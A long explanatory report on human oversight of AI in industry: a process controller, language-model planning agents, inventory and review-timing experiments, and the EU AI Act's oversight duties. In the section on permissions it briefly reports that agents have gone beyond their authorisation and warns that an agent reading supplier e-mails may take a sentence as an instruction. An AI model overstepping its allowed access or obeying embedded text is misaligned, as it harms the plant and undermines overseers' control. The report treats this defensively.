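The operators could stop the controller, but some evidently felt they needed permission. This is understandable, because stopping it would have interrupted a demonstration that had to last 30 days. But an operator who phones for permission loses time, and the colleague who answers can't see the column. A plant can avoid this by telling operators in writing that they may stop the controller whenever in doubt, and that nobody will hold it against them.

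The companies haven't published how often operators have stopped the controller since then, or why. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reduce this to 2%, partly to lighten the operators' workload further, which suggests that the column still takes some of their attention. A useful log would record every stop, every alarm that needed a response and every time the controller reached one of its limits. If it reached a limit every night, that limit would be partly controlling the column, even with no manual takeover on record.

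Staff now put the controller's reliability at 100% and say they can go back to the current model if a new one fails. They also say people can learn from its unusual valve moves, which is possible, though watching a good move doesn't necessarily teach someone when to make it.

### Running the column by hand after four years

Before 2022, an operator adjusted the valves about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. An operator hired since then may never have adjusted them during normal production. In their accounts, the companies don't mention manual practice or any test of whether operators can still run the column, and the loss of skill and awareness that Bainbridge described is a serious possibility. ENEOS Materials said it automated partly because experienced staff were retiring, so the people who know the manual method best may be the first to leave.

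The shutdowns may give operators some practice if they restart the column by hand. But starting the column is a different task from adjusting it all night as the weather changes.

The simulator used to train the controller is also a good tool for training people, who can practise on it without wasting steam or risking bad product. A trainer could let the controller run the simulated column, stop the controller without warning during a cold rainstorm, and measure how long the operator takes to steady the level. The same exercise would show how many operators on each shift can do the job. If only one can, the operator stop is a weak safety layer when that person is on holiday.

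### How a slow drift could go unnoticed

A column can run poorly even when its level is steady. Suppose deposits build up in a heat exchanger and the column needs 1% more steam each month. The controller can compensate, so the level stays within its range, the product stays good and no alarm sounds. After a year, the column uses almost 13% more steam.

The steam meter would show the increase, but not its cause. If manual control used 100 units of steam and the controller used 60, a year of deposits would raise these figures to about 113 and 68. The controller would still save 40% compared with manual control under the same conditions, but only 32% compared with the old manual figure. An engineer who sees only the meter could blame the controller for a dirty heat exchanger, or blame deposits when the controller's policy is unsuited to a new feedstock.

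To tell the two apart, she could measure the heat exchanger's performance directly and update the simulator to match. If the existing controller uses as much steam in the updated simulator as in the plant, and a newly trained one uses just as much, the remedy is to clean the exchanger. If the new controller uses clearly less, the existing controller's policy is no longer the best one.

A drifting level sensor is more dangerous because the controller can mask the drift. If the reading rises by half a percentage point a month relative to the true level, the controller will keep the reading on target while the true level falls. After a year, the level is 6 points too low, but the screen still shows a steady line. Manual operators would follow the same false reading, but they might notice that the valves needed unusual settings. Someone has to check the sensor against an independent measurement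 at fixed intervals, however well the column seems to be running.

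## Language-model agents in production and supply decisions

The controller in Yokkaichi works with measurements from one column and moves two valves. A planner built on a language model can use many more kinds of information and take many more kinds of action. It can read an e-mail from the foundry, look up stock in the company's software, start a scheduling program and write a purchase order. In *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) define an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, whereas ordinary workflow software always runs the same steps and a copilot makes suggestions when a person asks.

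Many overrides happen because the scheduling software lacks information that people have received in messages. A language-model agent could read those messages and update the schedule. If the foundry writes that castings due on Monday will come on Thursday, ordinary software keeps planning for Monday until somebody changes the date, whereas an agent could change it automatically. But the agent could also take "not before Thursday" to mean "on Thursday", or use an e-mail that a later one has corrected. The planner then has to check how the agent understood the message as well as whether the schedule is good.

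### From a request in words to a rule

In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) tested a system that turns an operator's request into a change on the production line. A language model translates the request into structured requirements. The software then generates several strategies, simulates them and discards those that break a mandatory limit. It shows the remaining strategy that best meets the throughput target to the operator, who accepts, revises or cancels it.

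The test used four simulated lines on which robots sort surgical instruments. The 28 test cases included some that the system should refuse, and it behaved as expected in 18. It stopped seven of eight invalid inputs, but completed only three of ten requests for a new strategy without help. In one case, it mistranslated a priority rule and ran the wrong rule in the simulation.

A simulation is a poor safeguard against that error because it shows a rule's effects but not whether the operator asked for that rule. Suppose a planner writes, "Run the housings before the brackets, unless that makes the gearboxes late." If the language model drops the condition, the simulation may show a feasible schedule with high output but late gearboxes. The software will discard that schedule only if the gearboxes' due date is a mandatory limit. The planner could catch the mistake earlier if the software showed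 her the translated rule before simulating it. One of the models that described Adige's decision trees probably made the same kind of error when translating rules into words.

Ko and Lin used a fairly small model on their own hardware, so a larger one might translate better. They also didn't compare the system with operators who set up the lines without it, and they leave its effect on the number of wrong decisions to future work.

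### One failed circuit board, followed through the agents

In November 2026, the chip company NVIDIA (2026) described its Factory Operations Blueprint, a design for adding a "factory manager agent" to a plant's existing software. The agent interprets a task using a language model and coordinates specialist agents. NVIDIA's example is a production line that mounts components on circuit boards.

The developers who install the system choose which decisions need an operator's review, so people's authority depends on how each plant's system is set up. The right-hand column below shows where a plant could sensibly place these decisions.

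| Step | What the agents do | Possible decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The line's camera inspection flags a board, and the manager agent starts an investigation | None |
| Second inspection | The visual inspection agent examines the board with an image model | An inspector decides doubtful cases |
| Transport | The fleet agent sends a robot to take the board to rework | None, if the robot keeps to approved routes |
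| Rework | The agents wait | A technician repairs or scraps the board |
| Investigation | The root-cause agent analyses machine data and writes a report with evidence and a proposed correction | A process engineer judges whether the evidence supports the cause |
| Correction | The agents wait | The engineer approves or rejects the new machine setting |

The correction needs the most care because a wrong machine setting affects every later board, while a wrong trip by the robot wastes a few minutes. The engineer also relies most on the earlier steps when making this decision. Suppose the image model misclassifies a shadow as a missing capacitor. The root-cause agent then searches the machine data for a cause. It may find a small pressure change in the nozzle that places capacitors, and the engineer then receives a well-argued report about a fault that doesn't exist.

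If each of four successive steps is right 95% of the time, and no step corrects an earlier one, the whole chain is right only about 81% of the time. The engineer can protect herself by looking at the board before reading the explanation.

When an operator asks about an alarm, the agent in NVIDIA's design returns an observation, a suspected cause and a recommended action, along with a record of how it reached them. The operator can use the record to check the answer. But NVIDIA wants the answer within seconds because the operator is waiting, and an operator in a hurry may not read the record.

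### A rush order in the same design

NVIDIA's second example is a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, which makes more than a thousand products a year. When a rush order arrives, agents run simulations that account for costs, existing orders, supplies and the set-up of the production lines, so a planner doesn't have to query each system by hand.

The agents might find that the plant can deliver 500 rush boards on Friday by delaying another customer's order by two days. Somebody in sales or planning still has to decide whether that customer can wait. Somebody also has to decide whether to release the new schedule to the lines. If the simulations took an hour, stock may have changed in the meantime, so the person releasing the schedule needs to see when the data was recorded as well as the result.

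NVIDIA says the system can help cut costs by up to 20% at Erlangen. This is a supplier's maximum, not an estimate of what an average plant would save. NVIDIA demonstrated the fleet agent with simulation software, and companies have to request early access to the blueprint. The example illustrates how such a system could divide the work, but it is not evidence that this division improves production.

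### What factories use and what they plan

Several large electronics manufacturers have announced projects with the blueprint. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), Foxconn is developing a system with hundreds of specialised agents. It projects an 80% improvement in the time needed to find the cause of a fault, 15% higher labour productivity and 10% fewer machine failures. Pegatron is building an agent to coordinate material transport and inspection. NVIDIA says that Wistron is adopting the blueprint, and that the software firm DeepHow is developing an agent for Foxconn that follows the steps of assembly work. NVIDIA credits the DeepHow agent with helping to raise the share of boards that pass the first time by 3%, but also describes the agent as under development. These gains are all projections or suppliers' claims.

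The World Economic Forum's *Human Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations* (2026), published in June, reports that fully autonomous production lines already operate in car, electronics and semiconductor plants. It credits robotics, machine learning and control systems in general, so it doesn't show that language models run any of these lines. A robot line can work without people because engineers have fixed almost everything it does in advance. In a press release issued the same day, *New Human-Machine Collaboration Framework to Prepare Industrial Workforce for Intelligent Factories* (2026), the Forum says it analysed more than 80 industrial jobs and expects three in four to evolve, but this forecast doesn't count installed systems.

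Interviews give a better picture of how companies actually use agents. Edwards and colleagues conducted 33 interviews at 28 companies, including several makers of circuit boards. Most of the companies used fixed automation, or gave agents narrow tasks and had people check the results, rather than using fully autonomous agents. The interviewees regarded this check as non-negotiable in safety-critical and regulated work.

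The interviewees thought the best early uses were repetitive data entry, searching large collections of documents, and coordinating work with many steps, such as answering a customer's request for a quotation. Edwards and colleagues did not single out scheduling as one of the main kinds of task. Data was often the obstacle. One engineer interviewed 22 specialists at his company and found 26 different data sources. An engineer at a contract manufacturer said customers scan old parts lists and send them as PDFs, so staff have to rebuild them by hand. A language model could save a lot of that typing, but if the scan shows last year's version of the product, the plant will order the wrong parts even if the model copies the list perfectly.

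Edwards and colleagues did not choose the companies at random, and the sample includes NASA and several defence firms, which have unusually strict rules. A furniture factory might be less cautious. However, The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* summarises a study from outside manufacturing that found similar caution. In its 306 survey responses and 20 interviews, teams with working agents relied on simple workflows and close human supervision. Finance and banking had the most agents in use.

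In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) help to explain why promising agents stay in the test phase. They interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about software development, not production. Seven companies used nothing more advanced than assistants, four used agents for limited tasks, and one used several agents together in regular work. Four of the 12 had also tried more advanced uses without putting them into regular work.

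The companies had two connected problems. Their agents often lacked information that staff had, and nobody could automatically check whether a result was what the company wanted. One company tested agents that assessed the risks of malfunctions, but could not use them for safety work because that required documented limits on the system's behaviour, which the agents could not provide. Planners can use software to check that a schedule is feasible and count the late orders, much as programmers run tests on code, but these checks do not show whether the schedule is what the customers wanted.

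The trade publication TechTarget describes the near-term use of agents in industry as coordination rather than control, which seems a fair reading of the interviews. In 2026, an agent was more likely to prepare a decision for a planner than to make it.

### Who should place the order

Whether people improve on an agent's decisions is a separate question. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested it with a game in which the player orders stock for one product. Orders take time to arrive, unmet demand is lost, and leftover units cost money to store. The profit in each period is

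*p* × units sold − *h* × units left over,

where *p* is the profit on one unit and *h* is the cost of storing it for one period.

A conventional ordering formula calculates a target from past demand, the promised delivery time and the two costs. It then subtracts the units in stock and on the way, and limits the size of each order. The language model receives this recommendation, the date and a description of the product, and can choose a different quantity.

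In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played games with up to three products, whose demand came from real sales data from the clothing company H&M. Each participant used a different way of working for each product, in random combinations, which gave 187 games in total. The score is the total profit divided by the profit from serving every customer without storing any leftover units.

| Who advises | Who places the order | Average score |
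|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Formula | 0.376 |
| Formula | Person | 0.466 |
| Formula | Language model | 0.482 |
| Formula and language model | Person (human control) | 0.534 |
| Formula, with a person's guidance every four periods | Language model (human oversight) | 0.464 |

People with control scored 0.072 higher than people with oversight, after adjustment for differences between participants and products (*p* = 0.0001). People with oversight scored slightly lower than the unguided language model, though that difference may be due to chance.

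The experiment changed both people's role and how often they could act. People in control made a decision every period, while overseers could intervene only every fourth period. Unlike an operator in Yokkaichi, who can stop the controller, overseers couldn't stop an order and could only write advice for the model to interpret. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that better models or a better way to give guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it. The result is therefore evidence against this weak form of oversight, not against supervision in general.

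People helped partly by noticing lost orders. Suppose the target is 300 units, with 60 in stock and 150 on the way, but 100 of those 150 will never arrive. The formula gives an order of 300 − 60 − 150 = 90 units, but the right number is 190. The language model sometimes failed to account for such losses and recommended the formula's number, and participants then ordered more than it recommended.

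### When the formula should have the last word

Baek and colleagues also compared the formula and the language model without people, on 1,320 test cases. The best arrangement depended on what went wrong. When delivery times were fixed, the model did best when it made the forecast and the formula calculated the order from it. The model could work out from the product description that swimwear sells in summer, and the formula did the arithmetic more reliably.

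With variable delivery times and a quarter of orders lost, the language model did better when it placed the order itself after seeing the formula's recommendation (a score of 0.385) than when the formula determined the order (0.218). But when demand was steady and delivery times were fixed, the formula alone scored 0.802 and the model alone 0.653, because the model tended to mistake random variation for patterns.

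The model also adjusted its stock too little for differences in cost. A company should hold much less stock when a lost sale costs the same as storing a unit for one period than when it costs 19 times as much. The formula had stock left over in 47% of periods with equal costs and 60% with the higher lost-sale cost. The language model alone had stock left over in 74% and 76% of periods, so it kept almost the same reserve in both cases. A planner would have trouble noticing this from a single order, because each order can come with a sensible explanation.

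The score also hides large losses, since Baek and colleagues counted any game that lost money as zero. This keeps a few large losses from dominating the average, but a company has to bear those losses, so it would also want to know how often each method loses money and how much.

### Why a team can do worse than its better member

The result in favour of human control is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of many earlier experiments. According to Baek and colleagues' summary, it found that teams of people and AI often do no better than the better partner alone.

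It is hard for a team to outperform both the person and the software working alone. If a planner makes the right decision 80% of the time, the software 85% and the two together 83%, the planner does better with the software's help, but the team still does worse than the software alone. Similarly, the Siemens workers who saw only a quality score were less accurate on average than the AI alone. A team can beat both partners only if they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right in a given case.

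Inventory players with the language model's advice seem to have outperformed both alternatives. They scored an average of 0.534 over the three products, while the better alternative for each product averaged 0.484. Baek and colleagues suggest that inventory control suits teamwork because players make many decisions in a row and have a lot of context to draw on. The people working "alone" also had the formula's recommendation, which probably made them harder to beat.

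Baek and colleagues estimated the minimum share of people who do better with the model's advice than both they and the model would do alone. A higher average score doesn't show that anyone does, because the average could also rise if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. For each player without the advice, the researchers took the higher of the player's score and the model's. Suppose 80% of these values are at or below 0.55, but only 30% of players with the advice score that low. Then at least 80 − 30 = 50% of people must do better with the advice than both they and the model would do alone.

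For the three products, this minimum was 60%, 30% and 36%. But each group had only about 21 players, and the method looks for the largest gap between two groups, so chance will usually produce some gap. With groups of this size, a gap must be roughly 38 percentage points to be significant in a standard test, and only the first product reaches that. For the second product, where the model did well on its own, the average individual gain was slightly negative, but not significantly. If this pattern holds, people will add less as the models improve, at least on problems the models already handle well.

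The players also managed one product at a time. A planner with 400 products who spends one minute on each order needs almost seven hours, and she is unlikely to judge the last hundred orders as well as a player who has only one product to consider.

### Two reviews in eight stages

People can't approve everything an agent does and still think about each decision. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (2026), an opinion article from ISM, an association of purchasing managers, argues that staff who have to sign off every reorder and schedule change begin to approve by reflex, and that beyond some point more checks make the process less safe. The experiments on complacency make this plausible, but that point will differ between plants.

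Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when a person should step in if she has time for only a few reviews. In their model, an agent works through *T* stages and a person reviews the work after *K* of them. The agent doesn't fully know what the person wants, so its errors grow with the number of stages since the last review. In the simplest version, the error is 1 in the first stage after a review, 2 in the second, and so on. A review reduces each error since the previous review to a fraction *κ* of its size, and later errors start again from 1. A review after stage *s* takes *η* × *s* effort, because there is more work to read at later stages.

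If *d* stages lie between two reviews, their errors add up to *d*(*d* + 1)/2 before the second review. The total to minimise is

*κ* × (errors in reviewed stages) + (errors after the last review) + *η* × (sum of the review stages).

One example has eight stages and two reviews, with *κ* = 0.2 and *η* = 0.5. If the person reviews after stages 3 and 6, the first three stages have errors of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units, and so do the next three. The reviews reduce these 12 units to 2.4. Stages 7 and 8 add 1 + 2 = 3 units that nobody corrects. The reviews themselves add 0.5 × (3 + 6) = 4.5, so the total is 9.9.

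| Reviews after stages | Errors left in reviewed stages | Errors after the last review | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 4.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 and 6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 2 and 7 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 22.9 |

Reviewing after stages 2 and 7 is the best pair. It costs as much as reviewing after stages 3 and 6 but leaves less uncorrected work at the end. If reviews cost nothing, it would be best to review after stages 4 and 8, with equal gaps. Luo and Ding prove that when later reviews cost more, the gaps before successive reviews in the best plan never get shorter. The gaps can stay equal, so even spacing is sometimes still best.

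The best plan also depends on how carefully the person reviews. If she is in a hurry and removes only 30% of the errors instead of 80%, the best plan is to review after stages 2 and 5, and the total rises to 15.8. In this example, better reviews help far more than better timing.

### Reviews before the plant commits itself

The model assumes that the agent can go back and correct earlier work, which is reasonable for a draft text but often wrong in a factory. Suppose an agent handles a rush order in eight stages and orders castings from the foundry in stage 5. A review after stage 7 comes too late to stop a wrong order, so the person should review the work after stage 4, whatever the general formula recommends. With one review fixed there, the best time for the other is after stage 7. The total is then 9.7, only slightly worse than without the early check.

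Later reviews don't always take more effort in a factory, either. An engineer who reviews a long report has more to read, but a planner who checks tomorrow's job list at noon has about as much to read as she did at ten. If the effort stays the same, the model provides no reason to schedule her checks early.

Luo and Ding have tested the model only on writing and web design. Agents wrote surveys of related research for 40 scientific papers and built ten web pages, working in ten steps with up to three reviews. Language models took the place of the human reviewer and also judged the results. Reviews raised the average quality of the texts from 3.9 to between 4.9 and 5.1 on a ten-point scale.

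The timing of the reviews made little difference to the texts, and the scores for the different plans differed by less than the measurement uncertainty. For the web pages, reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6 gave 7.7 points, and reviews after steps 2, 5 and 8 gave 7.6. The first plan looks better mainly because Luo and Ding calculate a plan's cost by adding up its step numbers, which gives 10 for the first plan and 15 for the second. They therefore assume that later reviews cost more. Both plans also have the pattern that the theory predicts, because the gaps in the second plan, 2, 3 and 3 steps, never get shorter either.

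No factory has tested the model in production. The model assumes that errors grow steadily, which may not be true in a factory. For example, a stock figure can be right for six stages and wrong in the seventh because a truck broke down. A plant could check its records for the stage where planners most often correct the agent, and place the reviews there.

### Permissions that do not depend on the agent

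In 2026, developers of frontier AI systems reported agents that had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. A plant should therefore enforce an agent's limits in the systems that carry out its actions, rather than rely on instructions to the agent. NVIDIA's blueprint includes software to enforce access rules. TechTarget recommends that buyers ask which systems an agent can access, what it can do there without approval, and what happens if its data is out of date.

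For the rush order, a plant could let the agent look up stock, orders and schedules, run simulations and save drafts. The purchasing software would send an order to the foundry only after the planner had approved it from her own account, which the agent can't use. The agent would have no connection that let it change machine settings. An agent that receives suppliers' e-mails may mistake a sentence in one of them for an instruction. These restrictions would limit the damage even if nobody had foreseen that sentence.

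Requiring planners to approve every small purchase would bring back the problem of reflex approval, so the plant might let the agent order items such as screws and gloves without approval, up to €500 per order. It would also need a daily limit, because the agent could otherwise spend €10,000 by placing twenty €500 orders. If the records show that planners rarely had a good reason to change the agent's orders, the plant can raise both limits in stages, as ENEOS Materials did with its controller's authority.

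## What European law requires of human oversight in factories

A plant can largely decide which actions of an AI system need a person's approval. It has less freedom if the system counts as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The supplier must then design the system so that people can oversee it, and the plant must assign suitable people to do so.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26, the AI Act's two main articles on oversight, but postponed the date from which they apply. It also clarified which AI systems count as safety components and moved machinery largely out of the Act.

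### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act distinguishes between a provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer, who uses it at work. A factory that buys its software is a deployer, while one that builds its own is usually both.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include late orders. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but a person doesn't have to approve every decision, so the overseer can be in the loop or on the loop.

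Suppose software assigns workers to production lines every morning, using their past speed and a strain score based on heart rate, and a shift supervisor oversees it. The provider must enable her to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

| Article 14(4) | What she must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice unexpected behaviour | She knows the strain score is unreliable for a worker whose medication slows the heart |
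| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she may approve a list just because the software produced it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows a high fairness score can mean that everyone dislikes the work equally |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She moves a worker to another line after the shift has started |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops automatic reassignments, and the last approved list stays in force |

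The Act describes automation bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This is broader than the definition used so far, because it would also cover a planner who has stopped checking. But point (b) only requires that the overseer can remain aware of the tendency. A warning on the screen might satisfy a literal reading, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Since the article also requires oversight to be effective, a careful provider would do more. For example, the software could ask the supervisor to place a few workers herself before it shows its own list.

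The stop in point (e) also requires a plan for what happens after someone presses the button. A distillation column keeps running when someone stops its controller, so the provider has to plan what or who takes over the valves.

### The employer's part

Article 26 sets out the plant's duties as a deployer. The central duty, given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. A supervisor who is formally allowed to override the software, but has to justify every override to an annoyed manager, arguably lacks authority. The operators in Yokkaichi who phoned before using their stop button may have been in a similar position.

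The plant must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the plant controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives about it.

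Article 26 leaves the plant free to organise its own staff and resources. It sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum time for each.

### A scheduler that only orders jobs

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III. The second is to be a product covered by the product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product's conformity.

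The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes. They date from May 2026, before the Omnibus, and are not binding. The final version should appear by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

A scheduler that puts pump housings before brackets is almost certainly not high-risk. It doesn't evaluate workers, so it falls outside the employment uses in Annex III. It is also not a safety component if a bad sequence can at worst delay a delivery, because purely financial loss is not endangerment under the draft. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation is also not a safety component.

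The answer could change if the scheduler were used for other tasks. If it learned how fast each operator works and gave urgent jobs to the fastest, it would be choosing people as well as jobs. If it were part of a press and decided when the brake needed inspection, a mistake could injure someone.

The European Commission treats connected systems as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and it explicitly mentions AI agents. A plant therefore could not avoid high-risk classification by having one agent sequence the jobs and another choose operators by their past speed.

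### Software that chooses who does which job

Point 4 of Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, and AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The supervisor's software allocates tasks this way, since it uses past speed and a strain score. The car-industry pilot that assigned workers by experience, preference and strain would probably be covered too, if a company sold or used it in the EU.

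The supervisor's approval of the list doesn't take the system out of Annex III. The European Commission writes that human involvement can't change a system's purpose and so has no effect on whether it falls under the annex. Systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, are exempt, but a system that profiles people can't use this exemption. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's work performance, reliability or behaviour, so a speed score counts as profiling.

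The boundary is less clear for software that uses only shift times and welding certificates. A certificate is a fact about a person, but checking it is more like checking that a machine has the right tool than judging someone's character. Law firms emphasise different points in the draft. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* says the Commission interprets the employment category broadly, while Faegre Drinker notes that routine, low-impact tools can fall outside it. A plant that wants its software to stay outside the category should keep workers' speed and behaviour out of the data. Software that only recommends how many people a department needs, without choosing them, has an even better case for exclusion.

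Office work can fall under the same rule. For example, purchasing software might assign orders to planners based on each one's record of successful overrides. That would be allocating tasks by individual behaviour, even though the purpose is to make better use of the planners' judgement.

### A camera that stops a robot

The European Commission's examples of safety components include a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and slows or stops the robot to prevent injury. This example leaves open whether the law requires outside assessment.

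The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, requires it for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The regulation doesn't define that term, and many camera systems use a model that stays fixed after training, which might not count as self-evolving. Even then, devices that detect people are on a second list, where the manufacturer may assess conformity itself if it applies the relevant harmonised standards. The draft treats components on both lists as high-risk, whichever procedure is used. The camera is therefore probably high-risk whether or not its model keeps learning.

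In the Omnibus, however, the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products covered by that regulation. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 14. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

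Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. The camera's manufacturer will have to provide for oversight, but the plant will have no duty under the AI Act to assign that oversight to a competent person with authority. General workplace safety law still requires the employer to assess risks and train workers. If the camera also measured how quickly each worker moved and reported this to the manager, it would fall under Annex III as well, and Article 26 would apply to that use.

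### A process controller with separate safety systems

A controller like the one in Yokkaichi is the hardest of the four cases. EU law doesn't apply to that plant, but it would apply to the same controller in Rotterdam or Antwerp.

Its purpose is to keep a level steady and save steam, which is not a safety function. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its purpose. The European Commission, for example, counts software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. It does not count software that only plans heating times if the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

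In the column, a wrong valve setting could cause an accident as well as waste steam, but fixed limits and an emergency shutdown guard against this. The amended Act doesn't specify whether to judge the controller's failure with or without those protections. Under the draft, the test is whether failure would endanger people or property in the context of the product, and the system's architecture and failure modes are evidence. This suggests that the protections count. If an independent shutdown with its own sensor handles every credible failure, the plant operator has a good argument that the controller is not a safety component. The argument is much weaker if the shutdown and the controller rely on the same level sensor.

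The controller must also belong to a regulated product. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres are in Annex I, and the draft says that an add-on or remote service can qualify. It may still be hard to decide whether software in a plant-wide control system is part of a particular vessel. If it is, and the vessel requires outside assessment, the controller is high-risk. Unlike the robot's camera, it would then be directly subject to Articles 14 and 26, because pressure equipment has stayed in Section A.

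| System | Probable result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler that only orders jobs | Not high-risk | Whether it also judges workers or decides on safety inspections |
| Software that assigns tasks by traits or behaviour | High-risk under Annex III | Whether simple checks of qualifications count |
| AI safety component of a machine | High-risk, but mainly under the Machinery Regulation | What the new AI requirements for machinery will contain |
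| Process controller with separate safety systems | Often not high-risk | Whether the safety systems are independent, and whether the controller is part of a regulated product |

### Machines whose behaviour changes

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and already contains some rules for machines that learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves. Annex III of the regulation, which is separate from Annex III of the AI Act, also sets three requirements for control systems with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour that work with varying degrees of autonomy:

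- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by software that ensures a safety function, and this data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

For example, a robot arm may learn that it can unload castings faster by swinging through the aisle. If the aisle is outside its defined space, the control system has to prevent the movement. This protection works even if the operator doesn't notice what the robot has learned.

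The regulation also requires manufacturers to adapt controls and displays to the operators who will foreseeably use them. Where relevant, the machine must communicate in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. Planners want something similar from a scheduler, but the rule applies to machinery, not planning software.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

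| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duties on AI literacy and most of the Act's bans |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, such as assigning tasks by behaviour |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |

Older systems are mostly exempt. If a supplier sells the first unit of an assignment program in November 2027, it can still sell the same type and model in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining the program on new data counts as a significant design change. The answer could determine whether Article 14 ever applies to software that its supplier retrains every month.

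Employers that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Until July 2026 they had to work towards a sufficient level, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. The AI Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Data protection law limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and workplace safety law covers AI-controlled equipment as it does any other equipment.

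### Responsibility without the means to catch errors

Ben Green (2022) objects to this approach to regulation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies then make a faulty system look safe, he says, and allow vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Green wants agencies to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

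The same thing could happen in a factory. Suppose the supervisor has ten minutes before the shift to approve 90 assignments, less than seven seconds for each. The software puts a man with a back injury on the line for heavy doors because his medical restriction is missing from the data. She approves the list, he gets hurt, and investigators find her name under the decision. She had the formal power to prevent the injury, but she couldn't have read 90 medical files in ten minutes.

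Green's claim does not hold for all factory work. The Siemens inspectors, who had a reference picture, rejected most of the AI's wrong verdicts. The claim is strongest where the overseer has no reference or no time to use one.

The AI Act also does more than put a person in charge. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the supervisor, and breaches can lead to heavy fines for the company. The provider has to make effective oversight possible, and the plant, as deployer, has to ensure that the supervisor has the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who gives her seven seconds per assignment could hardly claim to have supported her. A court or authority could use the same facts that excuse her as evidence against the company.

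This reply depends on someone enforcing vague terms like "necessary support", which might mean ten minutes or an hour. Legal scholars have pointed out that the causes of automation bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has to help overseers remain aware of this bias, but the plant decides how many people work the shift and how much time they have. After an accident, the provider and the plant can blame each other. The law also can't stop a manager from informally blaming the supervisor. The plant has no duty under Article 26 for the robot's camera.

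### How to test whether oversight works

Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to test oversight. Articles 14 and 26 contain no test procedure or pass mark. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying both articles, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that further guidelines on compliance would follow. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14. It uses the Act's 2024 text, but the Omnibus didn't change Article 14. A national guideline can help a company prepare, but it doesn't bind authorities in other countries.

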